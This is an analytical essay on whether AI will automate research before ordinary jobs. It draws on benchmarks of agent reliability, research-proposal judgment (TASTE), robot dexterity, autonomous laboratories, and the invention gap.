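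An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of a researcher's time, because the researcher also has to check its results. Suppose a researcher hands over a task that would take them three hours, spends half an hour checking the result, and redoes the task from scratch if the agent failed. Each task then takes the researcher an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. At a 90% success rate, the average would fall to 0.8 hours, most of it spent on checking.

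Automated science also needs good checking of its results. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In a survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents raise output per person by about two thirds by this estimate. The question was hypothetical, and people who use a tool all day may overrate it, but the result suggests that half-reliable help is already very useful.

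Agents do worse on longer tasks in both research and office work. It is an assumption that the same weakness causes the decline in both, because longer tasks of any kind offer more chances to fail.

### Choosing which research to do

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that a person had already chosen. Deciding what is worth doing is harder to test, because a poor choice may look reasonable until someone has worked on it for months.

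Baig, Joren and Benton tried to measure this judgment in *TASTE*, published in August 2026. They gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asked which proposal experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody can be certain which proposal is better, so they looked for pairs on which people tended to agree. According to Anthropic's post about the test, judging proposals well is a particularly effective way to improve research because some proposals are much more important or tractable than others.

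The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

A model that guessed on every pair would get 46 right on average, but could easily get anywhere from about 37 to 55. The 60% result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and Astra's score below 50% doesn't mean it judged worse than chance. The lack of improvement in newer models is more telling. Astra is one of the two leaders on Epoch AI's general index, so the ability to judge proposals does not seem to get better automatically as other scores rise.

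One objection is that the test measures agreement with a particular group of experts, who could be wrong. A model might prefer a proposal that the experts underrate, and only running both experiments would settle it. A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The reader also thought the model had used too little text to form a considered opinion, and noted that it couldn't search the web. Both the experts and the model might have judged better with more time.

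A larger set of proposals would at least reduce the role of chance. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,099 machine-learning proposals, taken from papers submitted to a conference, with the reviewers' soundness scores. It tests a narrower kind of judgment, because a sound experiment may still not be worth running.

Defenders of the science-first path can reply that taste matters less when an agent can try all of its ideas overnight, because it doesn't need to know in advance which is best. This is true of small computer experiments and many proof attempts, but not of a drug trial or a training run that occupies much of a company's hardware.

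*TASTE* most resembles the office tasks at Epoch AI on which models could not tell what would meet an employer's standard. Both require models to predict the judgment of experienced people without a written rule. The resemblance is incomplete, because the models at Epoch AI could suggest promising directions and had more trouble turning them into experiments. Nobody has yet shown that models which judge proposals badly are also the ones that deliver unacceptable office work.

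### Working in a laboratory

Most biologists and chemists, unlike mathematicians, need laboratories. Someone has to handle the samples, and until recently language models could hardly control a robot.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a walking robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

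GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting parts onto a cart, and walking the robot to its goal without knocking into packages. Every model could do the walking task. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes.

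The worst results came from ordinary housework. The models made 90 attempts in total to load a dishwasher and got only five dishes into the rack. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Clothes change shape when gripped, as do many things a biologist handles, such as tissue and flexible tubing. The test also includes pouring water through a coffee dripper with no more than 5% spilled, and many laboratory procedures would demand greater precision.

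Tests on physical robots also show low scores and fast progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the best system improved more than ninefold in three months on an index of relative ability, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. It adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

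A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by using machines built for the job. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. Many laboratories already use machines that dispense liquids or move plates of samples, and operating these depends more on giving instructions than on dexterity. *Robot-Use Agents* lists the delay between a model's commands as a limitation, but this delay matters less if the machine handles each movement itself.

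The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a well-known example, although it did not depend on a frontier model. Its robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray measurements, and its software used the results to choose new recipes. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that in many cases it had probably made a known compound and misidentified it.

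The robots performed their tasks, and the dispute was about interpreting the results. That is closer to Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment than to a dropped dish. The ordering mistakes at the Stockholm café also had nothing to do with physical skill. Clumsiness is well demonstrated and clearly limits what AI can do alone in an ordinary laboratory. But better dexterity would probably not fix the failures in business, and a specially equipped laboratory may not need it.

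### Whether ordinary jobs come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue more broadly in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, that people overestimate how much economic growth comes from deliberate research. Economies also grow because firms build more equipment, train workers and spread existing methods. An AI that could do most ordinary jobs would add to all of this, so they expect it to create far more value than one that only did research.

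A researcher's job includes much more than abstract reasoning, such as using equipment, working with colleagues and keeping track of projects for months. Erdil and Barnett argue that an AI able to do all of that could do most other jobs too, and that businesses would have every reason to employ it there. On their account, automated research would arrive during or after a visible transformation of ordinary work, and the café would be a sensible place to look for early signs.

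Broad automation could create most of the wealth and still come after the automation of AI research, if AI research needs fewer abilities than the average job. A job description also lists what researchers do now, which is more than research strictly requires. A biologist may order the gloves because nobody else will, but a laboratory could hire someone to do that and leave the analysis to AI.

Recent evidence counts against the claim about timing. The Rundown AI cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even so, it would be a large change in six months, while agents were still losing money running shops. Erdil and Barnett could answer that the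 missing abilities matter in the other 74%, and that leading a supervised task is far from doing a researcher's whole job.

Soon after the essay appeared, both helped found Mechanize, a company that builds training material for automating ordinary work. This gives them a commercial interest in the argument, though they may equally have started the company because they believed it.

Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. But in the same November debate, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. The two estimates are compatible because a median of 2040 allows a substantial chance of earlier dates. A leading advocate of broad automation therefore considers the science-first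 path a serious possibility.

The everyday failures are central to this argument because one of its claims is that research and ordinary jobs need the same abilities. The evidence for that claim is so far only suggestive. For example, CEO-BENCH agents had trouble turning good analysis into steady profits. No study has tested the same agents on both long research projects and real businesses to see whether they fail for the same reasons.

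### The invention gap

Research might also need the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Neither the games nor the business tests measure this ability, but ARC Prize plans to test this invention gap with ARC-AGI-4.

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a rule that its designers wrote, and the player only has to find it. But a scientist sometimes has to come up with a new concept without knowing whether there is one to find. If current methods can only recombine what people already know, AI might work through many open problems and then slow down once it runs out of existing ideas.

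Recombination is hard to distinguish from invention. Alpöge's idea for the Riemann proof was to combine two existing approaches, and many other celebrated discoveries also joined known ideas. A critic can always describe a machine's discovery as a recombination after the fact, so the claim needs a test agreed on beforehand.

Interviews with OpenAI researchers, described by The Rundown AI, offer some evidence that the gap is closing, at least in their own field. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they said the company's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgment, so the agents may be producing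 good ideas along with many bad ones that people have to filter out.

Of the missing abilities in this debate, invention has the least to do with running a café. The café agent needed to remember its orders and find out what equipment it had, and neither requires a new idea. Most people who could run the café well could not invent a new branch of mathematics. An AI could therefore get better at managing shops without becoming more inventive, or the reverse. A high score on ARC-AGI-4 would be evidence about progress in managing shops only if models that scored well on it also began to do better in business.

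Such a test will be difficult to design because an invention, by definition, has no answer written down in advance that a computer could easily check it against. The designers could instead define a goal and measure how well any solution achieves it, as engineers do when they test a new engine. That would make invention a verifiable task, and developers could then train models on it as they did on the grid puzzles.
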